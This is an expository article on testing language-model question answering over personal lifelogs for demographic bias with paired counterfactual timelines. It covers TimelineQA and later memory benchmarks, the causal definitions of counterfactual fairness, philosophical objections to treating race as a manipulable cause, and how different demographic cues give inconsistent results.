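# Paired counterfactual timelines for testing bias in question answering over personal histories

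## Questions about a recorded life, and the proposal to test them in pairs

A timeline, or lifelog, is a dated record of the episodes in one person's life, from weddings to lunches. Each entry gives a time, a short description and often a place. Few people write such a record on purpose. Most of the material accumulates in calendars, photo libraries, mail, shopping receipts, running apps and conversations with chatbots. Question answering over personal histories means using this material to answer a person's questions, such as "when did I last see the dentist?" or "how much did I spend in Japan?" Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of records and questions with known answers.

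A record of someone's life also includes names, religious holidays, schools, illnesses and arrests, which show what sort of person they are. A system that answers questions from the record processes these details too, and may then answer less well for some people than for others. One way to find out is to build a counterfactual pair, two timelines that match except for one chosen difference, such as the person's demographic group or a single life event, and ask the same questions about both. If the system gets more answers right for one timeline, there is a performance gap, and the tester would like to conclude that the system is biased.

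### From record to answer

Chat assistants with stored memory already do this kind of work. ChatGPT writes short notes about its users and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) sorts such notes by what they record about a person. In its example of a note about desires, the user wants to make changes in "his life", so the pronoun reveals the user's sex even though the note is about something else. Other systems search personal data directly. Christmann and Weikum (2025) describe one called ReQAP in *Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data*. It can run on a person's own laptop, using the files that services such as Netflix and Spotify let their customers download.

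A small invented timeline is enough to show the mechanics. It belongs to a woman named Emily and has ten entries.

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Emily's birth |
| 2012 | Starts college |
| June 2016 | Graduates from college |
| September 2016 | Starts a job at a library |
| 2019 | Marries Daniel |
| July 2021 | Attends a college reunion |
| January 2022 | Sees the dentist |
| March 2022 | Visits Lisbon |
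| May 2022 | Sees the dentist |
| October 2022 | Sees the dentist |

Emily asks four questions. When did I start at the library? (September 2016.) How many times did I see the dentist in 2022? (Three.) How long was it between leaving college and starting the job? (Three months.) Did I visit Lisbon before the reunion? (No, eight months after it.)

A language model can read all ten entries, but reading a real record in full takes far more computation, and some records are too long for it to be possible. *LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of a person's phone data, and its average record is 3.66 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Most systems therefore divide the work among three parts. A store keeps the episodes, either in their original form or condensed into notes. A retriever scores the stored entries for relevance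 to the question, usually by how close they are to it in meaning, and passes the best few to a reader. The reader, nearly always a language model, uses the question and those entries to write the answer.

Any of these parts can cause a wrong answer. If the retriever passes on Emily's January and October dental visits but misses the one in May, the reader counts correctly what it received but answers two instead of three. The reader might also receive all three visits and still answer two. If the store had earlier condensed the visits into "Emily sees her dentist regularly", no retriever or reader could recover the number. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) measures these three failures separately by checking whether a fact survives in the store, whether it is among the top five entries retrieved for a question that depends on it, and whether a model answers correctly from those five. A tester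 who compares Emily with a twin needs the same breakdown, because accuracy alone would show that the twin got worse answers but not whether the retriever had missed her dental visits or the reader had miscounted them.

### TimelineQA

The idea of testing with twin timelines comes from Tan, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *TimelineQA*, a benchmark built mainly at Meta. They first asked seven people what they would want to know from their own lifelogs, then sorted the resulting questions, about 600 in all, into 13 topics, from pet care to managing money. Real lifelogs are private, so they wrote a program that generates imaginary people and their lives.

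The program first creates a persona. It picks a birth date that makes the person between 18 and 75 years old, picks a gender and a name at random, and then draws an education, a career, a family, preferences and hobbies from probability distributions. Next it generates the events of the person's life from their eighteenth birthday to the present. It starts with lifetime episodes (schooling, jobs, marriage, children), then adds annual ones such as trips and medical checkups, monthly ones such as pet grooming, weekly ones such as buying groceries, and daily ones such as meals and chats with friends. Long episodes contain shorter ones. For example, a trip contains movements between places and an itinerary for each day.

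People seldom bake or have a dental checkup while travelling, so the designers can declare each of these episodes mutually exclusive with travel to keep the generated lives plausible. Before adding an episode to a day, the program checks it against those already there. A density setting (sparse, medium or dense) reflects that some people log everything and others only the highlights. Tan and colleagues generated 1,000 lives at each setting. A sparse life has about 15,000 entries on average, and a dense one has nearly 79,000.

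The text comes from templates. Each type of episode has a few stock sentences with slots for the details, and the program picks one at random, which produces entries like "I had lunch. I ate sushi." These entries don't read like a real diary. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were not trying to test linguistic variety.

The questions needed certain answers, which artificial timelines make possible. The program stores each episode both in English and in a logical, database-like form. It creates atomic questions, which a single episode can answer, along with the episodes themselves. For example, a meal with Sarah on 7 October yields "when did I meet Sarah?" and its answer. Complex questions come from 42 templates, such as "how many times did I X?" and "did I go to X before I went to Y?" The program answers these by querying the database, so no human annotator has to read 79,000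 entries and count. This is the design's most useful property for paired testing, because the program can compute a separate answer key for a twin timeline in the same way.

Emily's questions cover the main types. The question about her start at the library is atomic. The dentist question is an aggregate, since its answer is calculated from a set of episodes. Multi-hop questions combine information from several episodes. Finding the time between college and her job takes two entries and some date arithmetic, as does finding the order of Lisbon and the reunion. Both are also temporal questions, a label that overlaps with the other types. Tan and colleagues apply it even to a plain "when" question about one episode.

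These results are old, but one pattern in them has lasted. On atomic questions, a reader that copies its answer from the retrieved text was exactly right 82.6% of the time with a retriever trained on lifelogs, and 24.1% with the same kind of retriever untrained. On complex questions, the best score was 59.0%, from Tapex, a table-reading model that was trained on the task and given all the relevant episodes. With a retriever, it scored about 33%.

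Tapex's accuracy, 59.0% overall, fell sharply as more episodes bore on the answer. It was 85.1% with ten or fewer episodes, 52.5% with between ten and 100, 19.2% with between 100 and 1,000, and 4.3% with more than 1,000. Part of the drop came from the model's input limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off the ends of about a fifth of the inputs. Accuracy also varied with the kind of calculation, at 75.9% for counts and 11.1% for averages.

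### How well systems do now

PerQA, the benchmark that Christmann and Weikum released with ReQAP, is the closest successor. Their colleagues filled in questionnaires to create 20 fictional people, and a program generated about 40,000 events for each, some as structured records and others mentioned in emails or social media posts. The questions are harder than Tapex's. One is how often the person ate Italian food after playing football, when the only evidence of the meal may be a remark about a pizza oven. ReQAP turns each question into a tree of small database operations and runs them one after another. It got 38.6% of the answers right, or 52% if numbers within 10% of the correct answer count. Plain retrieval followed by a reader model got 14.9%.

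As of August 2026, the top score on the leaderboard at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *The ReQAP Method* was still 38.6%. That probably understates what is possible today by a good deal, because all six entries are methods from the 2025 paper, the strongest model in any of them is GPT-4o, and nobody has posted a score for a 2026 frontier model.

Results for newer systems come from other benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues tested memory systems on their simulated years, where information is scattered across chats, calendars, text messages and health records, and the best system scored 55.2%. In *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) then reached 61.5% on two of the ten simulated people, leaving out the questions that have no answer. They attributed the difficulty to repetition in daily life. "Had dinner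 with family" may occur hundreds of times in a year, and because the entries mean nearly the same thing, a retriever that searches by meaning cannot pick out the right one. They trained a small model to guess the dates a question is about and favoured entries near those dates.

They also gave the reader the correct evidence directly, and it scored 83.3%. So of the 38.5 points their system lost, about 22 were lost because the right evidence didn't reach the reader, and about 17 because the reader answered wrongly even with that evidence. Two more benchmarks from autumn 2026 allow the same comparison. *MemDerive* (2026) tests memory over records that keep changing. *To Memories and Beyond* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses years of photos and videos from seven real people, who explained what the pictures meant to them.

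| Share of answers correct | Memory or retrieval system | Whole history | Correct evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated years, two people (Sheng and colleagues) | 61.5% | not reported | 83.3% |
| Changing records (*MemDerive*) | 30.4–48.3% | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| Real photo archives, factual recall (Zhou and colleagues) | 46.8–69.4% | 72.6% | 85.5% |

Each row keeps the answering model fixed, so only the information the model sees changes from left to right. Scores fall a lot with dedicated memory systems. In *MemDerive*, even BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, beat all four of them with 58.3%. Answering models, however, have become good. The model in *MemDerive* rose from 80.0% to 93.3% when it could see the whole history and did a moderate amount of reasoning before answering.

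Performance still falls as questions draw on more records, as Tan and colleagues found. In *MemDerive*, one memory system's score dropped from 83.1% to 22.0% as questions came to depend on more records. In the photo archives, a model given the full history answered 78.0% of questions about single events, but 43.8% of those that required adding up or comparing several. Any current system can easily answer Emily's library question, and her dentist question is also easy because it involves only three visits. It would not be easy if there were 300 visits spread over a long life.

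People also want more than recall from a personal assistant. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict how 42 real people had answered a multiple-choice survey about their preferences. The 54 models, including several from the GPT-6 and Claude 5 families, were given four to six weeks of logs from each person, with about half of the entries synthetic filler. None of the survey answers appeared explicitly in the logs. With four options per question, the best model scored 55.0% from the logs alone.

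These numbers are mostly encouraging for a paired test, because present systems get some questions right and many wrong, and their errors could fall unevenly between the two timelines. A system that fails on nearly everything, as Tapex did with more than 1,000 episodes, fails on both timelines alike and shows no gap even if it is biased. A perfect system shows no gap either.

### The proposal and what became of it

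Tan and colleagues propose the twin timelines in the last paragraph of the TimelineQA paper before the references, in a section on limitations and ethics. They warn that nobody should use the benchmark to train models for decisions like job matching or insurance approval, then add that it could conceivably also help research on bias. A researcher would create two timelines that are identical except for the demographic group or a specific life event, such as "having dropped out of college or committed a crime", and then test whether the system performs differently on them. Tan and colleagues did not build any such pairs or measure any difference. In the same section, they say their imaginary lives are far from representative and probably coloured by the experience of the people who wrote the generator.

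Applied to Emily, the suggestion covers two different experiments. One gives her a name more common in another ethnic group and changes nothing else, and all four answers stay the same. The other has her drop out in June 2016 instead of graduating. The four answers still hold, but her life has changed in substance, and a reader could reasonably question why she attended a college reunion.

Nobody seems to have published the experiment as Tan and colleagues described it, although controlled variation is familiar in this field. *MemTrace* (2026), for example, repeatedly tests models on the same fact about a user while varying the type of question, the age of the memory and whether the evidence is present, missing or contradicted, but it does not vary the person.

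*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a trial of this proposal. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 user profiles, one with money, connections and a privileged background, and the other with obstacles in place of those advantages. They put a profile into a language model's memory, then gave the model a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as what Kevin most likely feels when he hears of an unexpected promotion. Kevin is not the user, so the right answer should not depend on the profile. Nine annotators looked for questions where it might, and the team dropped those.

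Several of the 15 models did better with the advantaged user in memory than with the disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.6% against 76.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.1% against 77.4%. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, went the other way, with 58.7% against 65.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile at all, so adding either profile lowered its score by more than 10 points, compared with a gap of 2.7 points between the two profiles.

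This is good evidence that details remembered about a user's life can change answers they have no bearing on, but the experiment falls short of the proposal in three ways. The questions were about Kevin, so it did not test whether a disadvantaged user gets worse answers about her own past. The profile went straight into the prompt, so it did not test for retrieval errors either. And the two versions differed in many ways at once. Fang and colleagues recognised this last problem and ran a follow-up with 81 personas that systematically combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity. They found differences there too, in directions that varied from model to model.

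Social scientists used this method long before language models existed. They call it an audit study, or a correspondence study when it is done by mail. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with names common among white Americans got a call back from roughly one employer in ten, and those with names common among Black Americans from roughly one in fifteen. Bertrand and Mullainathan could test only whether employers treated the two groups differently, because there was no answer key for which applicants deserved a call. Question answering has a key, so a tester can check whether the system was wrong more often about one twin.

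### From a gap to a verdict of bias

Suppose a tester builds many pairs like Emily and her twin, asks the system thousands of questions, and finds 80% of answers correct for one group and 74% for the other. The tester needs five premises to conclude that the system is biased against the second group and that this bias harms that group's users.

1. The timelines differ only as intended. This is harder to arrange than it sounds. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) re-examines a set of 9,450 prompts for testing bias, in 1,890 groups whose members were supposed to differ only by race. With the racial term taken out and the articles corrected, 1,729 of the groups still differed in their wording. Behind the premise stands a formal idea, counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a decision would have been the same had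 the person belonged to another group.

2. The system reads the difference as intended. A new name for Emily may suggest an ethnic group, or a social class, or nothing in particular. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) places either a first name such as Tyrone or an outright label such as "Black male" in a model's memory before the same medical question, and its title gives the upshot.

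3. The right answers are known, and the questions are equally hard on both sides. Invented lives make the first half manageable. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, give 480 invented people plans, self-reports and device logs that contradict one another, and can still compute every correct answer because the program keeps a hidden table of what each person did. Whether two answers ought to agree at all is a separate matter, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sorts its 2,582 counterfactual pairs into those where they should, those where they should not, and those where either is reasonable. As for difficulty, an edit that gives one twin more episodes to count makes her questions harder, and the drop from 85.1% to 4.3% in TimelineQA shows how much that can matter.

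4. The gap exceeds what irrelevant edits produce. Renaming Emily to Claire, say, should change nothing, yet it may flip some answers. So may running the same timeline again. Sheng and colleagues repeated every evaluation three times, and on questions about time and updated facts the score of one memory system had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, with no edit of any kind. The tester's gap is six.

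5. The result carries over to real users. Zhang and colleagues collected logs from real people partly because, as they point out, the behaviour of synthetic users departs from that of real ones. Christmann and Weikum had 20 students run ReQAP on their own data. The students judged 45% of the answers correct when the questions came from the benchmark, with small adjustments to fit their lives, and about 28% when they had thought of the questions themselves. If accuracy can move that far because different people wrote the questions, a gap of six points between two invented women may not survive the move either.

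## What it means for two lives to differ in one thing

The first premise requires two timelines that differ only as the tester intended. Suppose the tester wants Emily's twin to be a Black woman named Lakisha. Changing the name in the birth entry is easy, but deciding what should happen to the other nine entries is harder. A Black graduate might have waited longer for her first job. If so, a timeline in which the twin starts at the library in the same month as Emily leaves out an effect of the change. To apply the definitions used in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes and effects, the tester must choose whether to include such effects.

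### Counterfactual fairness

The formal idea behind this premise, counterfactual fairness, comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. In symbols, a system satisfies it if, for every person,

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a]$$

for every output y and every other group a′ that the person could have belonged to. Here a is the group she actually belongs to, and x is everything else on record about her. U stands for background causes that nothing else in the model influences, such as talent or luck. Ŷ is the system's output. The subscript a′ means that someone sets her group to a′ and lets the consequences follow. So the chance of each output has to be the same whether her group stays as it is or changes, and both sides of the equation concern the same woman.

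Setting an attribute is different from observing it. To observe it, a tester finds people who already belong to the other group and looks at how the system handles them. People whose records match Emily's may still differ from her in ways the records don't show. For example, if discrimination lengthens job searches for Black graduates, a Black woman who still found a library job within three months was probably luckier or better qualified than Emily. To set the attribute, the tester keeps Emily's background and changes her group. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework Kusner and colleagues use, writes this as do(A = a′), where A is the group.

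To work out the result, the tester needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. The tester infers Emily's background from her record, replaces the equation for her group with the fixed value a′, and recomputes every variable that depends on her group, keeping the background the same. For a real person, inferring the background is largely guesswork. A program that generates imaginary lives can skip this step because it can reuse the random draws that produced Emily.

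For question answering, the formula has to change so that Ŷ records whether each twin's answer matches that twin's own answer key, rather than the answer itself. Otherwise, a system that correctly gave Emily and Lakisha different starting dates would count as unfair.

### Two twins for Emily

"The same life but for one thing" can mean two things. On the edited-record reading, the tester changes the name and leaves every other entry alone. On the rerun-life reading, the tester changes the person's group and generates the life again from the start, keeping any other differences that result.

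The later events in Lakisha's timeline depend on the causal model. If she applies for jobs as fast as Emily did but gets offers at the lower rate that Bertrand and Mullainathan's callbacks suggest, her expected wait grows from three months to about four and a half, so the tester might have her start work in November. If the tester also supposes that the later start led to lower pay and a worse dental plan, Lakisha might see the dentist only once in 2022.

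| | Emily | Edited record | Rerun life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily | Lakisha | Lakisha |
| Graduates | June 2016 | June 2016 | June 2016 |
| Starts at the library | September 2016 | September 2016 | November 2016 |
| Dental visits in 2022 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The literature often blurs the difference between an edited record and a rerun life. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes counterfactual fairness as changing only the protected attribute, "everything else remaining equal", which sounds like an edited record. Kusner and colleagues, however, hold constant only what does not depend on the group, so their definition is about rerun lives. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes the two using the example of a 27-year-old man who has a 60% chance of getting a loan. Someone who asks whether a woman would have had the same chance, but ignores how sex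 is connected to the applicant's other features, is testing individual fairness, the older idea that similar people should get similar treatment, rather than counterfactual fairness.

The choice matters because the two readings can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than others do but drive no more aggressively. In an example with invented numbers, a driver's liking for red equals her aggression, plus one if she belongs to that group. A member of the group with an aggression of 2 therefore has a liking for red of 3. The table gives her risk score under two pricing formulas.

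| Insurer's formula | Actual driver | Group edited, liking for red kept | Life rerun in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for red | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Liking for red, minus one for group members | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first insurer doesn't use race, so editing race in the driver's record doesn't change her price. But she pays more than she would have if she had belonged to the other group. The second insurer uses race to work out her true aggression and gives her the same score in both lives. But it fails the edited-record test, because the edited driver still has a liking of 3 and the formula now attributes all of it to aggression.

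Kusner and colleagues found a case like the first insurer's in data on 21,790 American law students. They trained a predictor of first-year grades without race or sex as inputs, so editing those labels alone could not change its predictions. The predictions did change when they changed students' race in a causal model and let admission-test scores and earlier grades change with it. Changing sex made little difference, because sex hardly affected the scores in the fitted model. The experiment shows how a system can pass one test and fail the other, but it is weak evidence about law schools because the researchers assumed the causal model's structure.

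A question-answering system can also be in the second insurer's position. Emily asks whether she saw the dentist in the winter of 2022, and the answer is yes because she went in January. If a tester edits her record to say that she lives in Sydney, a careful system will take winter to mean June to August and answer no. Counting that change as bias would penalise the system for something that helps Australians.

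### Direct and total effects

In causal inference, the edited record corresponds to a direct effect and the rerun life to a total effect. The usual illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) works through this case in detail. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the difference vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places relative to applicants.

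Let S be sex, D the choice of department and Y admission, with D = f(S) and Y = g(S, D). The total effect of sex is the change in admissions when S changes and the choice of department changes with it. A direct effect is the change in admissions when only the first input to g changes. The controlled direct effect is the difference in admissions between marking every form "male" and marking every form "female" when everybody applies to the same department, say mathematics. The natural direct effect is the change in admissions when applicants stay in the departments they would have chosen anyway and only the sex on the form changes.

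A tester who writes one neutral record and puts two names on it is trying to measure a controlled direct effect. To measure a natural direct effect, the tester would first generate the life that Emily would have led as a member of her group, and then change the name. The two effects can differ. For example, the name Lakisha might make no difference on a neutral record but cause the system to make mistakes on a record full of details typical of another group.

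Building both twins lets a tester split a gap into parts. Suppose the gap of six points, 80% against 74%, came from comparing Emily's life with Lakisha's rerun one. The tester then puts Lakisha's name on Emily's record and gets 79%. The name accounts for one point and the different life for the other five. A developer would look for the cause of the one point in how the system handles names, and for the cause of the five in how it handles late starts and gaps. (The split can come out differently if the tester instead puts Emily's name on Lakisha's record, since the name may matter more in one life than in the other.)

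Some effects of group membership may not be unfair, so Kusner and colleagues add a path-specific version of their definition, in which the modeller decides which causal paths from the group to the outcome are unfair. Variables that are not on an unfair path keep their actual values, and the rest change. In the Berkeley case, they judge the higher rejection rate among women acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department. In a path-specific version of Lakisha's timeline, she might start work in November but still have three dental visits, because the tester thinks the system should cope with a delayed career but doesn't want her question to be easier because there are fewer visits to count.

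### Which twin to build

The edited record is the right tool for asking how a system treats a label. American courts have asked this about employers. Under a ruling that Pearl relies on, quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the test is whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if "everything else had been the same". Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains why a rerun life would be the wrong comparison there. A candidate rejected for a job last week presumably isn't asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. In that life she probably wouldn't have applied for the job.

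A personal assistant answers questions from each user's own records, and those records can differ between groups. If Black users change jobs more often, and the system handles job changes badly, they get worse answers even if it ignores race. A test that changes only the race stated in a record cannot detect this. To measure how well the system serves Black users, the tester also has to change the events that would have been different, such as the job history.

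The choice also depends on responsibility. In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, the legal scholar Jim Greiner points out that holding someone's earlier history fixed in effect excuses the decision maker for it. The law usually does excuse an employer for discrimination an applicant faced at school. But it may not let a university spend less on women's sports because its female students show less interest, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest. The developer of an assistant did not cause Lakisha's longer job search, but does decide whether the assistant works well on records like hers. The rerun life is therefore the better test for any claim about quality of service, and the edited record is better for a claim that the system reacts to race itself.

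Rerun lives are much harder to justify, though. Kusner and colleagues concede that nobody can fully test the equations behind a counterfactual, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), the modeller must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. Lakisha's single dental visit came from a guess about pay and insurance. If the guess is wrong, the developer is testing a life that few Black women lead, and that life may have a stereotype built into it. With an edited record, everyone can at least see exactly what changed.

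### Whether anyone could be the same person but for race

In a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this apparently perfect paired test is good evidence of discrimination but does not isolate the effect of race, because there is no such effect to isolate.

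Kohler-Hausmann's argument starts from the view, common among social scientists, that race is a social category. Slavery, segregation and other institutions attached meanings and unequal chances to certain physical features, and on this view race consists of those meanings and chances. A white Eddie Murphy aged 23 would need a different past, since growing up Black in America shaped his schooling, speech and humour. She compares the attempt to isolate race with trying to find the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing history, language and institutions, which would leave nothing recognisable as either country.

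Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turn this into an objection to the causal diagrams themselves. The diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one can change one link without changing the others. This works if sex causes department choice the way a thrown rock breaks a window. But some relations are constitutive, meaning that one thing is part of what makes the other what it is. Belief in the resurrection, for example, is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, a modular diagram would treat "Catholic" as the same category with one changed effect, which is absurd. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works similarly, and that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. So they reject the idea that one can set department choice aside and find discrimination in what is left.

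Both of Emily's twins are open to this objection. For the rerun life, the tester has to separate being Black from its consequences, and Kohler-Hausmann denies that the two can be separated. The edited record has a subtler problem. In her example, two applicants list the same high-school diploma on their résumés, but because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, an employer may take the diploma to mean something different for a Black applicant than for a white one. Likewise, a language model trained on human writing might associate Lakisha's college reunion with a different sort of college than Emily's, so their entries may carry different information even though they match word for word.

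Kohler-Hausmann does not want to abolish paired tests. She thinks they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment. In her view, that moral judgment, together with knowledge of what race is, makes the difference in outcomes discriminatory. Without that judgment, a preference for Emily over Claire would just be odd, as a dislike of freckles would be.

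The test of a question-answering system is still mostly sound despite this problem, because it relies only on the judgment that anyone who asks how often she saw the dentist should get the right number. If the system gets it right for Emily and wrong for Lakisha, few people would defend the difference. But the tester can't claim that race, apart from everything that goes with it, lowered Lakisha's score by six points.

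The objection is also weaker for pairs that differ in one life event. Emily could have dropped out in June 2016 after the same first 22 years, so only the later entries are in doubt. A difference in race would date from her birth, which puts every entry in doubt.

### Changing the signal instead

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study the decision maker and define the treatment as the race the decision maker perceives, so they don't have to change anyone's race. The treatment takes effect at the moment of first perception. Schooling and work history come before that moment, so the researcher can hold them fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference.

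For Emily, the question becomes whether the system answers differently when her record says Lakisha. Editing the record is then the proper experiment, and no one has to imagine Emily living another life. But it matters when the name is changed, because an assistant with stored memory may have written its notes months before the question, and the name could already have influenced what it kept. A tester who changes the name only in the finished notes misses any bias in how the system wrote them. To test the whole system, the tester has to change the name before the system stores anything.

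Kohler-Hausmann replies that this only moves the problem into the decision maker's head, because race affects how employers understand a list of qualifications; they don't first read the list neutrally and then add race to it. She also points out that the method assumes it makes no difference how the decision maker learned the person's race. That assumption looks doubtful for language models, given the earlier finding that testing with names and testing with explicit labels can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

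Weinberger makes a different objection, that we can recognise discrimination in Bertrand and Mullainathan's results without knowing how many people sat on a hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's name. He adds that a hirer's perception of race cannot stand in for race throughout a causal model, because it plays no part in how the applicant got her qualifications. Weinberger proposes to keep race in the model and say that the experimenter manipulates a signal of it. A difference in callbacks is then evidence of racial discrimination if the names differ only in what they convey about race. He argues that this is compatible with race being socially constructed. His proposal suits the edited record well, since it specifies what the tester changed and what else must be true for the change to count as one of race.

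Another reply, from Sen and Wasow's *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), treats race as a bundle of elements, some of which a researcher can change, such as name, neighbourhood or dialect. Kusner and colleagues defend race and sex as causes on similar grounds, arguing that setting someone's race is shorthand for many specific changes, each perhaps possible alone but not all together. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the elements get their effects from being bundled, so there is no reason to expect one of them to have the same effect when a researcher changes it alone. A tester who takes this objection seriously can still report a gap for names and another for dialects, but has no grounds for adding them up into an effect of race.

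Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, themselves call the approach a partial solution. They recommend using elements that a researcher can change and that correlate closely with race, such as surnames. About 90% of people named Washington are Black, and about 98% of people named Yoder are white. If a system answers Emily Yoder's questions better than Emily Washington's, the tester has learned something about how surnames affect its answers. How much the tester has learned about race depends on what the system associates with those surnames.

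## How a demographic group is signalled to the system

The second premise is that the system interprets the difference between the twins as the tester intended. A tester who changes the name Emily to Lakisha wants the system to treat the record as a Black woman's. But the system receives only text, and it may not interpret the new name that way. Text that signals a person's group is called a cue, and bias tests mostly use four kinds.

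| Cue | What the tester changes | On Emily's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The person's name | "Emily" becomes "Lakisha" wherever it occurs |
| Explicit label | A statement of the group | A stored note adds that the user is a Black woman |
| Dialect | The wording of entries or questions | "I have had a toothache for a week" becomes "I been having a toothache for a week" |
| Past conversations | Earlier chats with the assistant | The store also holds a Black woman's old chats on unrelated subjects |

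These cues alter a timeline to very different degrees. A label adds one line and leaves Emily's ten entries unchanged. Dialect changes the wording that the retriever matches against the question, so it could cause retrieval errors even in a system with no associations about race. Past conversations add a lot of text, and if the system stores them, they can displace the dental visits from the few entries the retriever passes to the reader.

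Most tests use one kind of cue and report the result as the effect of the group. This is justified only if other kinds of cue would have given the same result.

### One group, four cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues checked this with 14.8 million prompts. They used two small open models (LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B) and GPT-5.2, a frontier model from December 2025. The prompts were questions about whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request for a job, or whether someone such as an employer or landlord was breaking the law. The team chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender. For example, the salary questions include every legitimate reason for paying someone more or less.

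The cues signalled a Black or white, male or female user. The names came from three published lists, each with 50 names per group. The past conversations were real chats from datasets that record each person's race and gender. In one of them, a Black man asks whether he could convert a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, a question that does not indicate his race. For the dialect cue, a language model translated the prompts into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations.

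For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer with no cue. They listed these shifts for each cue and group, then correlated the lists. A correlation of 1 means that two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in the same proportions, while 0 means that the shifts under one cue don't help predict those under the other.

| Lists of shifts compared | Average correlation |
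|---|---|
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, name and explicit label | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialect and any other cue | 0.49 |

A note that the user's name is Tyrone changed the answers in almost the same pattern as a note that his name is Todd, while putting the question in Black dialect changed them in a rather different pattern. Knowing the kind of cue helps more than knowing the group when predicting which answers will change.

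A correlation ignores any constant difference between two lists, so a model could be consistently harsher towards one group even with a correlation of 0.98. The average answers show that such differences were small. When the team reran GPT-5.2 on a sample of the questions, it answered yes to between 72% and 92% of the health questions, depending on which cue was used, if any. In the full experiment, the share of yes answers under any single cue was at most 8% higher for one race than for the other. The average salary it recommended ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across cues, and the racial difference under any one cue was below 2%.

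The direction of these small gaps changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, the model clearly favoured Black users under at least one cue and white users under another. The favoured gender also changed with the cue in eight of the nine. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users got 4% fewer yes answers than white users under one cue and 2% more under another. A tester who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

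Dialect caused much of the disagreement. It differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations, past conversations in five, and names rarely. The design may explain part of this, because Tonneau and colleagues had no white dialect to compare with the Black one and used standard English and no cue instead. A model that simply handles non-standard grammar differently would show the same gap. Such a gap could still harm people who write this way, but it is weaker evidence that the model reacts to race.

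### Whether the system notices

Different cues could give different results because some of them signal race only weakly to the models. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts again and asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model classified the user as Black.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo2 | GPT-5.2 |
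|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Past conversations | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

If a tester changes the name Emily to Lakisha and finds no gap in GPT-5.2's answers, the model may serve Black and white women equally well, or it may not have inferred that Lakisha is a Black woman. The choice of name list matters a lot, since one list produced four times as many correct guesses of the person's demographic group as another.

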